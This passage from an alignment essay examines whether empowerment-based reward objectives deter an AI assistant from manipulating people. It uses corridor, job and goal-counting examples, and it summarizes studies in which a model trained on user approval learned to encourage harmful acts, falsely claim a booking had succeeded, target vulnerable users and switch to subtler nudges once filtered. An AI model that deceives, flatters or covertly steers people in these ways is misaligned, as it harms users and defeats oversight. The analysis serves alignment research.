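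Other cases are harder to classify. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat his food or he will hurt himself. The threat changes what her actions lead to, because she can no longer refuse the food without Mark hurting himself. By Raz's standard, Mark has interfered with her options, which makes his threat look more like coercion, although Klenk treats it as a clear case of manipulation.

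Yet Mark's threat needn't lower Carola's empowerment either. Her two actions led to two different outcomes before the threat and still do after it, so her empowerment stays at 1 bit. One of the outcomes is now dreadful, but capacity doesn't measure how good or bad an outcome is. A threat lowers capacity only if carrying it out would leave the victim able to do less, as killing them would. So some interference with options doesn't lower capacity, just as interference with decisions doesn't, and the match with Raz's contrast is looser than it first appears.

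Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* discusses the "roach motel", a website design that obstructs users by making a subscription hard to cancel. It exploits people's habits without deceiving them, and it doesn't seem to restrict their options enough to count as coercion. Whether it lowers empowerment depends on how far ahead empowerment is calculated. Suppose the only outcome that counts is whether the subscription is still running, and cancelling now takes eight clicks instead of one. Over five clicks, the user's empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero, but over ten clicks it stays at 1 bit. An assistant with a short horizon would therefore have a direct reason to avoid this design, but one with a long horizon wouldn't.

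The second premise is only that *some* manipulation doesn't change consequences, and Janice's case is enough to establish that. The conclusion applies only to the empowerment term. Du and colleagues' reward also has a term for other matters, where a designer could put a penalty for lying, but the reason not to lie would then come from that penalty.

### The door at the end of the corridor

The most serious objection concerns lies. Suppose door 2 is at the far end of the corridor, out of sight, and the assistant bricks it up. The person has three doors left, so empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the assistant instead leaves the door alone and falsely says that somebody has bricked it up, empowerment stays at 2 bits, but the person is no more likely to visit room 2 than if the wall were real. Nobody can decide to use a door they think is bricked up, so the lie seems to have taken away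 an option. If so, Raz drew his contrast too sharply, and lies are not examples of manipulation that changes only the choice.

Anyone can press any four digits, so in one sense anyone can open a safe with a four-digit code. Empowerment uses that sense, so it is 1 bit here, because some sequence of digits opens the safe and others leave it shut. But for someone who doesn't know the code, any attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the only choice that counts is whether to try a random code, the capacity is about 0.00005 bits, which is much closer to what people mean when they say they can't open a safe.

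The standard measure of empowerment counts an action as available whatever the person believes about it. If a deceived person keeps the option, the assistant has manipulated them without reducing their options. If they lose it, as the objector claims, the measure doesn't count the loss, so the assistant's score is unaffected in both cases. The objection is a good reason to doubt that empowerment measures options in the sense people care about, but it gives the assistant no reason to tell the truth.

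A designer could change the measure to count an action only if the person knows what it leads to. Counting the options that people believe they have would be a mistake, because the assistant could then raise its score by convincing them that a brick wall was a door. With the new measure, the lie about door 2 would lower the score by about 0.42 bits, so the assistant would have a direct reason not to tell it. But the assistant would need a model of what each person knows, and empowerment was attractive partly because it avoided guesswork about people's minds. The change also wouldn't help Janice, who knew exactly what she could do.

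The problem remains if the channel starts at the person's intentions instead of their movements, so that it links the room they mean to go to with the room they end up in. If the assistant swaps the signs for rooms 1 and 2, everybody who means to go to room 1 ends up in room 2, and vice versa. Each intention still leads reliably to a different room, so the capacity is still 2 bits. Mutual information depends on whether different inputs lead to different outputs, regardless of whether people arrive where they wanted to go.

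### Counting the person's mind

The outcomes so far have been mostly external, such as rooms and subscriptions. But people's actions also affect their own minds, as when they read a book or sleep on a decision. A designer could include a person's beliefs and desires among the outcomes, so that the ability to change one's own mind counted towards empowerment.

Suppose a reader has four books on a disputed question, each of which would reliably lead them to a different opinion. Choosing which one to read gives them 2 bits of influence over what they will think. If an assistant first makes them so certain of one answer that none of the books can change their mind, that influence falls to zero. If empowerment includes this kind of influence, an assistant that maximizes it has a direct reason not to indoctrinate people.

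Maximizing this sort of empowerment gives an assistant no reason not to trick a reader into reversing an opinion, provided the books could still change the reader's mind as much as before. The measure also gives odd results for firm convictions. Someone who believes whatever they read last has more of this empowerment than someone who has thought hard about a question and is unmoved by most books, though the second person may be much harder to manipulate.

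The mind can also interfere at the start of the channel, between deciding and acting. Suppose an assistant makes someone so afraid of door 2 that whenever they decide to take it, they go through door 1 instead. If the designer counts the fear as part of the environment, deciding on door 2 now leads to room 1, so only three rooms are reachable and empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58. If the designer counts it as part of how the person chooses, door 2 remains available and empowerment stays at 2 bits. The mathematics doesn't determine where to draw this line, but there is a good case for counting a phobia or an addiction as part of the environment.

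But the designer can't treat the person's whole mind as part of the environment. Calculating empowerment means taking a maximum over ways of choosing, which requires something that could choose in any of those ways. If the environment already includes everything that determines the person's choice, nothing is left to vary. So some part of the person's decision-making has to stay outside the channel, and an influence that acts only on that part doesn't lower the empowerment the assistant is maximizing.

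### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele compares two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works at philosophy all day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after thinking carefully about her life, she decided that other things deserved more of it. Beth's dean then has psychologists secretly give her Ann's values. She becomes as devoted to her work as Ann is and doesn't have to force herself to do it, because valuing something, in Mele's sense, means both being drawn to it and believing it good.

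Ann and the new Beth have the same abilities. In the same office, with the same library, any action would lead to the same results for either of them, so their empowerment is equal. It was also equal before the treatment, because Beth could have worked Ann's hours then but preferred not to. The dean's treatment therefore didn't reduce Beth's empowerment, as measured in bits.

Including people's histories in the description of the state wouldn't fix this, because Beth can't change the fact that the dean had her values rewritten. That fact stays the same whatever she does next, so it adds nothing to the mutual information.

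Philosophers disagree about whether a person's history matters to their moral responsibility. Harry Frankfurt, in a passage Mele quotes, says it makes no difference how someone came to have the attitudes they act on. Mele tests such views with pairs of agents who meet all the proposed conditions for responsibility and differ only in their past. He concludes that history does matter. McKenna (2012) replies that philosophers on Mele's side have not discredited their rivals.

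Whether the dean wronged Beth is a separate question from whether she is responsible for her work. Someone can agree with Frankfurt that she is now as responsible for it as Ann is for hers, and still think the dean wronged her. Frankfurt's view also requires a person's present attitudes to meet a certain condition, while empowerment has no such requirement.

An assistant that talks to people is unlikely to do anything so drastic, but Klenk describes a milder example of the same kind. Zaire, an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, yet she begins to have doubts. She can still do everything she could do before.

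### Does indifference amount to manipulation?

The argument so far is that an empowerment maximizer has no direct reason to avoid some kinds of manipulation. On Klenk's account, manipulation is influence by someone who doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons. This suggests the stronger conclusion that such an assistant manipulates people whenever it succeeds in influencing them.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives two conditions for manipulation. The influence must be aimed at a goal, and the method must not have been chosen in order to reveal reasons. An empowerment maximizer easily meets the second condition, even when what it says is true and relevant, because its score has no term for revealing reasons.

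According to *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), an assistant can manipulate people without having intentions, because its function can count as its goal. Klenk's example is YouTube's recommendation system. Its function is to keep people watching, and it can select an extremist video regardless of whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch.

The first condition causes more trouble for the argument, because it excludes accidental influence. An assistant that unlocks a door to increase someone's empowerment may change where they go without aiming to. If it is indifferent to which door the person takes, its effects on their choice are accidental and so, on Klenk's account, not manipulation. The argument therefore applies only to an assistant that is indifferent to *how* people decide but not to *what* they decide. An empowerment maximizer can easily be like that, since some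 choices lead to situations with more empowerment than others, and training will reinforce whatever words move people towards them. "Whenever its influence works" should then mean whenever the assistant uses an influence because it raises the score. Even this is too narrow, because Klenk's definition of manipulative action concerns the aim and the disregard for reasons, and so also covers failed attempts.

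The conclusion may still be too broad to be useful. If someone asks the way out, and a helpful porter and this assistant both truthfully answer that the exit is through door 3, then on Klenk's account the assistant has manipulated that person, while the porter has only helped. Klenk admits that all generative AI systems might be manipulative by this standard, which would make it harder to tell legitimate uses of them from illegitimate ones.

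As a practical test, Klenk tentatively suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said if it had been trying to reveal reasons. "The exit is through door 3" would pass, but "Everybody takes door 3" probably wouldn't. A single comparison can't show whether an assistant tells the truth only because the truth scores best. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation so that a misleading answer scored higher, and see whether the assistant switched to it.

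## When does an empowerment maximizer gain by changing what people choose?

An assistant that maximizes capacity has a motive to mislead someone only when doing so raises its score. Such situations exist, but maximizing capacity removes one large class of them. Designers usually train assistants to satisfy people's preferences. An assistant trained this way can raise its score by giving a person more of what they want, but it is often easier to shift the person's preferences toward the way things already are.

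### Making people easy to please

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it does that, and she goes back to her old diet. She ends up truly content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

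The standard model of an assistant gives the person a single fixed reward function, so it can't represent what went wrong here. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates outcomes. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The designer then has to decide which θ to use when evaluating the assistant.

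Suppose a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob would rate the first video at −100, but once converted, he would rate each later one at +100. If the system scores each video by Bob's rating at the time, converting him gives a total of zero after two videos and a positive total from the third onward. According to Carroll and colleagues, systems that maximize clicks over time approximately follow this scoring rule.

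A designer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measured them, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Judging everything by his final preferences is worse, because the system then gains by converting him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either rewards influence people may well object to, or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

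An empowerment score contains no ratings from Bob, so the designer doesn't have to choose between his earlier and later selves. If the converted Bob could do everything the old one could, the system gains nothing by converting him. Carroll and colleagues say a scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if *every* policy that maximizes the score changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing. A pure capacity score creates no such incentive here, because leaving Bob's preferences alone is among the best policies, tied with converting him.

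### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) shows how strong a model's incentive to please users can be. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to win approval from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then used those ratings to train the version for the next round. The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts in four kinds of setting.

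Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the model learned to encourage them. When the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The model strongly agreed with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. When users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

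In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it and the rest rewarding sound advice. The model learned to use cues about the user's character to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Two attempts to fix this only partly worked. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's results on publicly available safety tests. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example with a question about whether they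 really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

All of this happened with simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice had a good time and then rated the chatbot more highly. But there has since been evidence from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this was one of several changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

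In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on what the assistant said, which they often regretted. The ratings cover whole conversations, so we can't tell from them how the same people would have rated a better answer.

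Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which stands in for human approval during training and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They took 360 prompts designed to provoke distorting answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the rate of distorting answers much. So the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated seems to exist in real approval data, but training needn't pass it on to the assistant in full.

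An assistant scored on the user's capacity would gain nothing from a thumbs up. As with the recovering alcoholic, it would also have an indirect reason to give sound advice to the user who is tempted by drugs. The booking case is less reassuring, because a non-refundable ticket to New York leaves the user with less money and unable to spend the weekend anywhere else. An empowerment maximizer could therefore also learn to ask about the weather to discourage the user from booking.

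### The settled post

Suppose a person must choose between a settled job, which leaves nothing further to decide, and a job that leads to eight further options. If the assistant doesn't interfere, they would take the settled job 90 per cent of the time. The assistant's score is the sum of the person's one-step empowerment at the moment of this choice and at the next moment.

At the first moment the person has two options, so their empowerment is 1 bit. At the second moment it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if they chose the open position and zero if they chose the post. If p is the probability that they choose the open position, their expected total empowerment is 1 + 3p bits.

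| What the assistant does | First moment | Second moment, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone (p = 0.1) | 1 bit | 0.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Persuades them to favour the open position (p = 0.9) | 1 bit | 2.7 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Removes the post | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3.0 bits |

Persuasion scores highest. If the assistant removes the post, it loses the bit at the first moment, because the person no longer has a choice. If it uses persuasion, it keeps that bit, since capacity doesn't depend on which option the person actually takes, and it gains most of the 3 bits at the second moment. The same mechanism that gave the assistant an indirect reason to keep people out of a room with no exit also gives it a reason to talk them out of a job they want.

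Persuasion beats abolishing the post only if p exceeds 2/3, so an assistant that persuades poorly would do better to abolish the post. An assistant that discounts the future still gains by persuading. If the second moment counts γ times as much as the first, persuasion gains 2.4γ bits over leaving the person alone, which is positive unless the assistant ignores the second moment.

The persuasion needn't be dishonest. If the person hadn't noticed how much the open position offers, a frank description might raise p to 0.5, for a total of 2.5 bits. But if a false rumour that the employer is about to go bankrupt would raise p to 0.9, the total would be 3.7 bits, and an assistant that learns from this total will come to spread such rumours.

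Readers of Cannell's essay raised a similar worry. One imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday or brainwashing them to want more power, so that they would gather more resources for themselves. The reader couldn't see why the formula would favour the first plan. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would create more wealth by doing the work itself than by brainwashing anyone into doing it.

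That answer is partly right. If the assistant could give the settled post eight onward options, both choices would lead to 3 bits of empowerment, and the assistant would gain nothing by steering the person. But the post would then no longer be settled, and the person wanted a settled one.

Another reader predicted that such an AI would have an incentive to persuade people to want power for its own sake, whatever they wanted before. Cannell denied that it would have any incentive to change people's long-term goals, since it could serve those goals just as well as any others. He allowed that it might have an incentive to change how much they care about the near future compared with the distant one. This is a large concession, because people's patience affects when they settle down, what they save and what they will give up for each other.

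### One score or many

In this example, the assistant has a motive to steer because its score adds up the person's capacity at successive moments. The designer could instead measure capacity once, at the start, over both steps together. The person can end up in the post or in any of eight other places, so their empowerment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. This is the same whether they take the post nine times in ten or one time in ten, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading them. Removing the post would lower the score to 3 bits, which gives the assistant a small reason not to remove it.

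This repair has drawbacks. Reinforcement learning normally collects reward at every step, and both Du and colleagues and Myers and colleagues train their assistants that way. Summing the score also directs help to where people are likely to go. Suppose the assistant can add either a second option inside the settled post or a ninth onward option to the open position. With the summed score and p = 0.1, the first is worth 0.9 bits and the second about 0.017, so the assistant improves the job the person will probably take. With the single score, each improvement raises the number of possible outcomes from nine to ten and is worth about 0.15 bits, so the assistant no longer has any reason to prefer the one the person is likely to use.

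The summed score depends on what the person will probably do. This dependence leads the assistant to give useful help, but it also gives the assistant a motive to steer the person's choices. A designer who removes the dependence to eliminate that motive also loses the useful help.

A longer look-ahead doesn't remove the motive if the assistant still adds up its scores. Suppose the first score covers both steps and the second covers whatever remains. The total is then 3.17 + 3p, or 3.47 bits if the assistant leaves the person alone and 5.87 if it persuades them to favour the open position. Removing the post gives 3 + 3 = 6 bits, so coercion scores higher than persuasion unless persuasion works more than about 94 per cent of the time. The post is only one of the nine outcomes counted in the two-step measure, so removing it lowers the first score only from 3.17 to 3 bits.

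An assistant that works with someone for years would need either a single score with a very long horizon or a series of new scores with shorter horizons. A series is harmless if the assistant gives no weight on Monday to Tuesday's score, because it would then have no reason to steer the person towards having more options on Tuesday. But it would also have no reason to do any other work on Monday whose benefits come only after Monday's horizon ends.

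### A reward for indecision

Effective empowerment has the opposite fault. The person in the corridor who nearly always takes door 3 scores about 0.10 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone who chooses at random, so an assistant could raise the first person's score by about 1.9 bits by making them choose at random too.

The assistant could change people's choices without lying, by praising the other rooms, raising doubts about room 3 or asking "Are you sure?" every morning. Withholding information might be enough. A newcomer who knows nothing about the rooms may well choose at random, while one who has read an accurate guide will go where they want to go, so hiding the guide keeps the score up. An assistant that tries to satisfy preferences would at least have a reason to share the guide.

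Whether the assistant has a motive to unsettle people depends on what it knows about them. Suppose it serves a thousand people choosing among four doors, a quarter of them strongly prefer each door, and it can't tell them apart. Each person is predictable, but the group's choices are spread evenly, so the score is already at its maximum of 2 bits and unsettling people would not raise it. If the assistant remembers each person's habits, the score for each of them falls to 0.10 bits, and unsettling them would raise it. This is a problem because remembering people's habits is one of the main ways to make an assistant more useful.

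The horizon also matters. The theorem by Myers and colleagues concerns the distant future, when the effects of today's choice have faded. Someone who always acts at random then has an effective empowerment of zero, so an assistant would gain nothing by making people act purely at random. But over the ten or so steps of the paper's experiments, which door someone took may still matter a great deal, and an assistant can gain bits of empowerment from a random choice before its effects fade.

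### Hovering above the landing pad

Capacity measures have trouble with any decision that deliberately uses up options. Du and colleagues tested their assistant as a co-pilot in a simple video game where the player has to land a spacecraft on the Moon. When they gave the empowerment term too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground.

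A reader of Cannell's essay cited this result against him, along with the examples of a tourist on a deep-sea submarine trip and an environmentalist who agrees to be tied to a tree. The reader argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept what follows, even if it leaves them less able to act. Cannell answered that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after the landing, landing would best preserve the pilot's options. He also thinks that many apparent sacrifices convert one kind of power into another, as when the tourist gives up money and gains a good story.

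Cannell is right about the pilot with years to live, because that pilot will have more options after landing. His answer fails for anyone who has a good reason to land but little to do afterwards. The co-pilot could keep the craft in the air only by taking over the controls. An assistant that could talk might instead persuade the pilot not to land, and the settled post suggests that persuasion would often score better than force.

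Death reduces empowerment to zero. Another reader imagined deciding to die after five hundred good years, and asked how an empowerment maximizer would react. Cannell accepted that a machine devoted solely to her empowerment would always aim to keep her alive. He counted this in its favour, because a wish to die usually comes from suffering that the person would rather have relieved. He gave the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray damages his brain. Before the damage, the man would have wanted someone to protect him.

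That is a good argument about this man, and about many people in a crisis, who need care and can recover. It doesn't apply to someone with an incurable illness who has thought about it for months and refuses another round of treatment. A decent doctor would try to protect the first patient and listen to the second. Capacity goes up if either of them lives longer, so an assistant maximizing that score has the same kind of reason to change both their minds.

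Marriage resembles the settled post but is less extreme. Like training to be a surgeon, it closes some options and opens others, and an empowerment maximizer would encourage it when it opens more than it closes. But people don't usually marry to gain options. Part of the point of a vow is that it closes them, and a vow that either partner could drop without consequence would be worth less to both. An assistant that adds up capacity over the years would gain by encouraging a hesitant couple to wait whenever marriage would leave them with fewer options, and it could gain again by encouraging them to wait the following year.

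The single score does a little better, because being bound is one of the outcomes it counts. In the example of the settled post, an assistant that made it impossible to settle would lose 0.17 bits, so it has a weak reason to leave commitment possible. It has no reason to help anyone keep a commitment they have made.

Effective empowerment penalizes commitment to a vocation especially heavily. Consider a violinist who practises on 99 mornings out of 100. Even if practising and not practising lead to reliably different results, her decision carries only about 0.08 bits. If she became so unsure of her calling that she was equally likely to practise or not, it would carry 1 bit. An assistant with accurate information about her habits would gain up to 0.92 bits for each morning she was this unsure.

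Assistants that serve preferences can also give people bad help with choosing a career. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy and he would come to hate it. An assistant that judges everything by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. An assistant that maximized capacity wouldn't do this for the sake of his old ambition, but if poets have few other options, it might keep him from poetry even if he would have loved it.

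### Would getting caught cost too much?

A defender of empowerment could reply that manipulation is a bad strategy. Once people discover that an assistant has manipulated them, they stop listening to it. They lose the help it would have given, so they can do less, and the assistant's empowerment score falls. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore be honest to avoid that loss.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which, roughly, clickbait gets a recommender system more engagement now but makes users trust its recommendations less later. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it, which they say was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But they also show that a longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to produce a net gain, as with Bob's conspiracy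 videos. Planning further ahead can therefore strengthen the motive to manipulate as well as the reason not to.

For the settled post, the false rumour scored 3.7 bits and the frank description 2.5, so lying gains 1.2 bits. If the person discovers the lie with probability q and the assistant then loses L bits of future score, honesty has the higher expected score when q × L is greater than 1.2. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, L has to exceed 12 bits, which is the capacity of four more choices among eight options. An assistant that expects to help someone for years could easily have that much to lose, so the reply has some merit. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery, L has to exceed 120 bits, or forty such choices.

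People may not be very good at noticing manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. For some participants, the agent had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. Between 76 and 87 per cent of those who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for a neutral one. In decisions about money, 13 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had only a hidden aim, and 29 per cent did when it also had a list of psychological tactics. In emotional decisions the figures were 8 and 10 per cent, not reliably different from the 2.5 per cent who suspected the neutral agent.

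Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they suspected anything, so some may have had unspoken doubts. Participants also had no chance to live with their decisions and discover later that they were bad. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, people who had sent messages written by the assistant sometimes regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most people who had acted on a false belief confirmed by the assistant kept believing it. Although a bad outcome can expose bad advice, it may not expose a false belief if the person uses that belief to explain the outcome.

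An outside auditor could check for manipulation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect it from a conversation alone. They gave customer-service assistants a hidden sales goal and looked for replies that used a customer's vulnerability, such as distress or lack of money, as a reason to accept the offer. Detectors trained for the task identified such replies with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Language models without that training averaged at most 62 per cent. Detection was weaker for kinds of vulnerability that weren't in the training data. These assistants manipulated customers because an operator had given them a goal, so the replies of an assistant that had learned to manipulate people to increase capacity might look different.

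Better detection would raise q and strengthen the deterrent, but only against manipulation that somebody is likely to detect. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest how a learning system responds to that kind of pressure. When they filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped telling a lie that users would eventually have discovered and began using a nudge that was harder to recognize. When few users were vulnerable, the therapy assistant behaved badly only towards them. An assistant that needed to preserve trust would have a similar reason to manipulate subtly, and to target people who were unlikely to notice or to be believed.

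Trying to keep a user's trust can also make an assistant less honest. Alice might stop using an assistant that kept reminding her about her health, and then it couldn't help her with anything else. If the assistant values her trust only because that trust preserves her capacity, it has a reason to tell her what she wants to hear, which is the fault that an empowerment objective was supposed to remove.

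The reply is weakest where the assistant has changed the person's goal. Someone who cancels a trip because of a lie will be angry to learn the truth. But after the dean's psychologists have given Beth a passion for philosophy, she thinks her work is worth all the time she gives it, and she might thank them if she found out what they had done.

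## Do measures based on people's goals penalize manipulation?

Unlike channel capacity, goal-based power takes account of what people might want, by measuring how reliably a person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals. An assistant that maximized this measure would have a direct reason to avoid some kinds of manipulation, though often a very weak one.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed a detailed measure of this kind for an assistant to maximize. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised version from conditions they think a measure of power should meet.

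### From goals to bits

In this framework, a goal is a set of world states that a person might want, such as all the states in which they are in room 3. The assistant has a list of possible goals but no beliefs about which of them the person has. It also has a model of how someone with each goal would behave, which can account for that person's mistakes, habits and false beliefs.

The assistant first uses the model to work out C(g), the chance that a person with goal g would attain it, reduced a little for every step they would have to wait. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The assistant then raises each C(g) to a power ζ, which has to be greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

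Power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)^ζ

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they have scores log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ matters when success is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham want a choice between two certain outcomes to count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The two certain outcomes give a sum of 2. The two tosses have four possible outcomes, each with a chance of 1/2, so their sum would also be 2 without the exponent. With ζ = 2, the sum for the tosses is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so their score is zero instead of 1 bit.

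Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because of a symmetry argument. In the corridor with four doors, let the possible goals be the four rooms and ignore the waiting time. A person who always gets to the room they want scores 2 bits. A person who ends up in a random room whatever they want has a C of 1/4 for each goal, and so scores 2 − 2ζ bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the first person as having all the power and the second as leaving it all to nature, so they think the two scores should be equally far from zero. That requires ζ = 2, which gives the second person −2 bits. Someone who always ends up in the same room scores zero.

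### Pressure and persuasion in the corridor

Suppose the assistant repeats "door 3" until the person takes that door 99 per cent of the time, whichever room they want, and each of the other doors about 0.33 per cent of the time. C is then 0.99 for room 3 and about 0.003 for each of the other rooms. The squares of these values sum to about 0.98, so the person's power falls from 2 bits to about −0.03 bits.

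If the assistant instead makes the person want room 3, they take door 3 just as often, but now by choice. The sum still includes all four rooms. Someone who wanted room 1 would still take door 1 and get there, so C is 1 for every goal and power stays at 2 bits. The person's real goal doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it doesn't affect the score.

The measure therefore penalizes stopping a person's actions from depending on their goal, but not changing the goal itself. The table compares this measure with capacity and effective empowerment for a person who is initially equally likely to want each room.

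| What the assistant does | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes them take door 3 whatever they want (99%) | 2 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Makes them want room 3 (99%) | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Raises doubts until they pick at random, whatever they want | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Bricks up door 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Falsely says that door 2 is bricked up | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
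| Swaps the signs for rooms 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(In the two rows about bricks, anyone who wants room 2 picks another door at random.)

Goal-based power handles several cases better than the other measures. The lie about door 2 lowers it exactly as much as a real wall would, because somebody who wants room 2 doesn't get there in either case. Swapping the signs lowers it by a whole bit, since people who want room 1 or room 2 now end up in the wrong one. A person who doesn't know the code to a safe has almost no power over whether it is open, and telling them the code raises their power to 1 bit. An honest description of the rooms that leads someone to prefer room 3 doesn't lower their goal-based power, though it does lower their effective empowerment.

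### Did she change her mind?

These results depend on the model of how people with each goal behave. Take Janice, who cancelled her holiday in New York after a weekend of her father's reproaches. A model might describe her as still wanting to go but too guilty to get on the plane. C for New York then falls from 1 to 0, and her power over where she spends the holiday falls from 1 bit to zero. Another model might describe her as now wanting to stay at home and spare her parents the worry. Under this model, somebody who wanted to go could still go, so her power stays at 1 bit. Janice cancels in both versions, and her father's behaviour would be manipulative in both under most of the philosophical accounts.

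Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals partly because different goals can explain the same behaviour. This ambiguity also makes it hard to learn how people with a given goal behave. Someone who takes door 3 on 99 days out of 100 may have 2 bits of power or roughly none, and nobody can tell which by watching them. An observer could ask them, or move the contents of room 3 to room 1 and see whether they follow.

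The model also has to represent how the assistant's words affect people. In the 2026 version, the assistant's earlier actions can affect people's behaviour only through the present state of the world. If a designer's description of that state includes the doors but not what the person has heard, the calculation will miss the effect of the assistant repeating "door 3". Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and call the result "wishful thinking". For example, a model could assume that anyone who gave in to pressure had really changed their mind.

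### One goal in a thousand

People have more than four possible goals. Suppose there are N of them, all certain to succeed, and the assistant frustrates only the one that the person really has. The sum falls from N to N − 1, so the cost in bits is

log₂ (N / (N − 1))

With four goals, the score falls by 0.42 bits. With 1,000 it falls by 0.0014 bits, and with a million by about 0.0000014. In each case the person loses the one thing they wanted, but that loss affects the score less as the list of goals grows.

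A very small gain elsewhere can make up for the loss of the person's real goal. If a lie puts that goal out of reach but leads the person to a place where they could attain two previously impossible goals, the sum rises from 1,000 to 1,001. An assistant that maximized this measure would tell the lie.

The way the assistant chooses its actions weakens the deterrent further. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to maximize the score ruthlessly, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. In the 2026 version it therefore chooses at random, giving each action a probability proportional to 2^(β × its score). A higher β makes it more likely to pick the highest-scoring action. Suppose β is 5, and a dishonest action differs from an honest one only in frustrating the person's real goal. The assistant is then honest about 81 per cent of the time with four goals, and 50.1 per cent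 of the time with 1,000.

Most manipulation affects more than one possible goal, which limits the problem. If door 2 leads to a wing of the building where people could pursue 250 of the 1,000 goals, the lie about the bricks again lowers the measure by 0.42 bits. Gaslighting someone until they distrust their own judgment about everything would lower it far more. But the measure gives almost no protection against narrow deceptions, such as a lie about one medicine or one plane ticket, and these can do a lot of harm.

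The penalty also depends on how the designer divides up the list. Suppose 997 of the 1,000 goals are different things to do in room 3, and each of the other rooms counts as a single goal. The penalty for locking the other three doors would then be only 0.004 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. As one alternative, they consider counting every possible state of the world as a goal. The designer would then no longer choose the list, but it would be enormously long, so the penalty for frustrating any one goal would be even smaller.

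### What an assistant gains from people's mistakes

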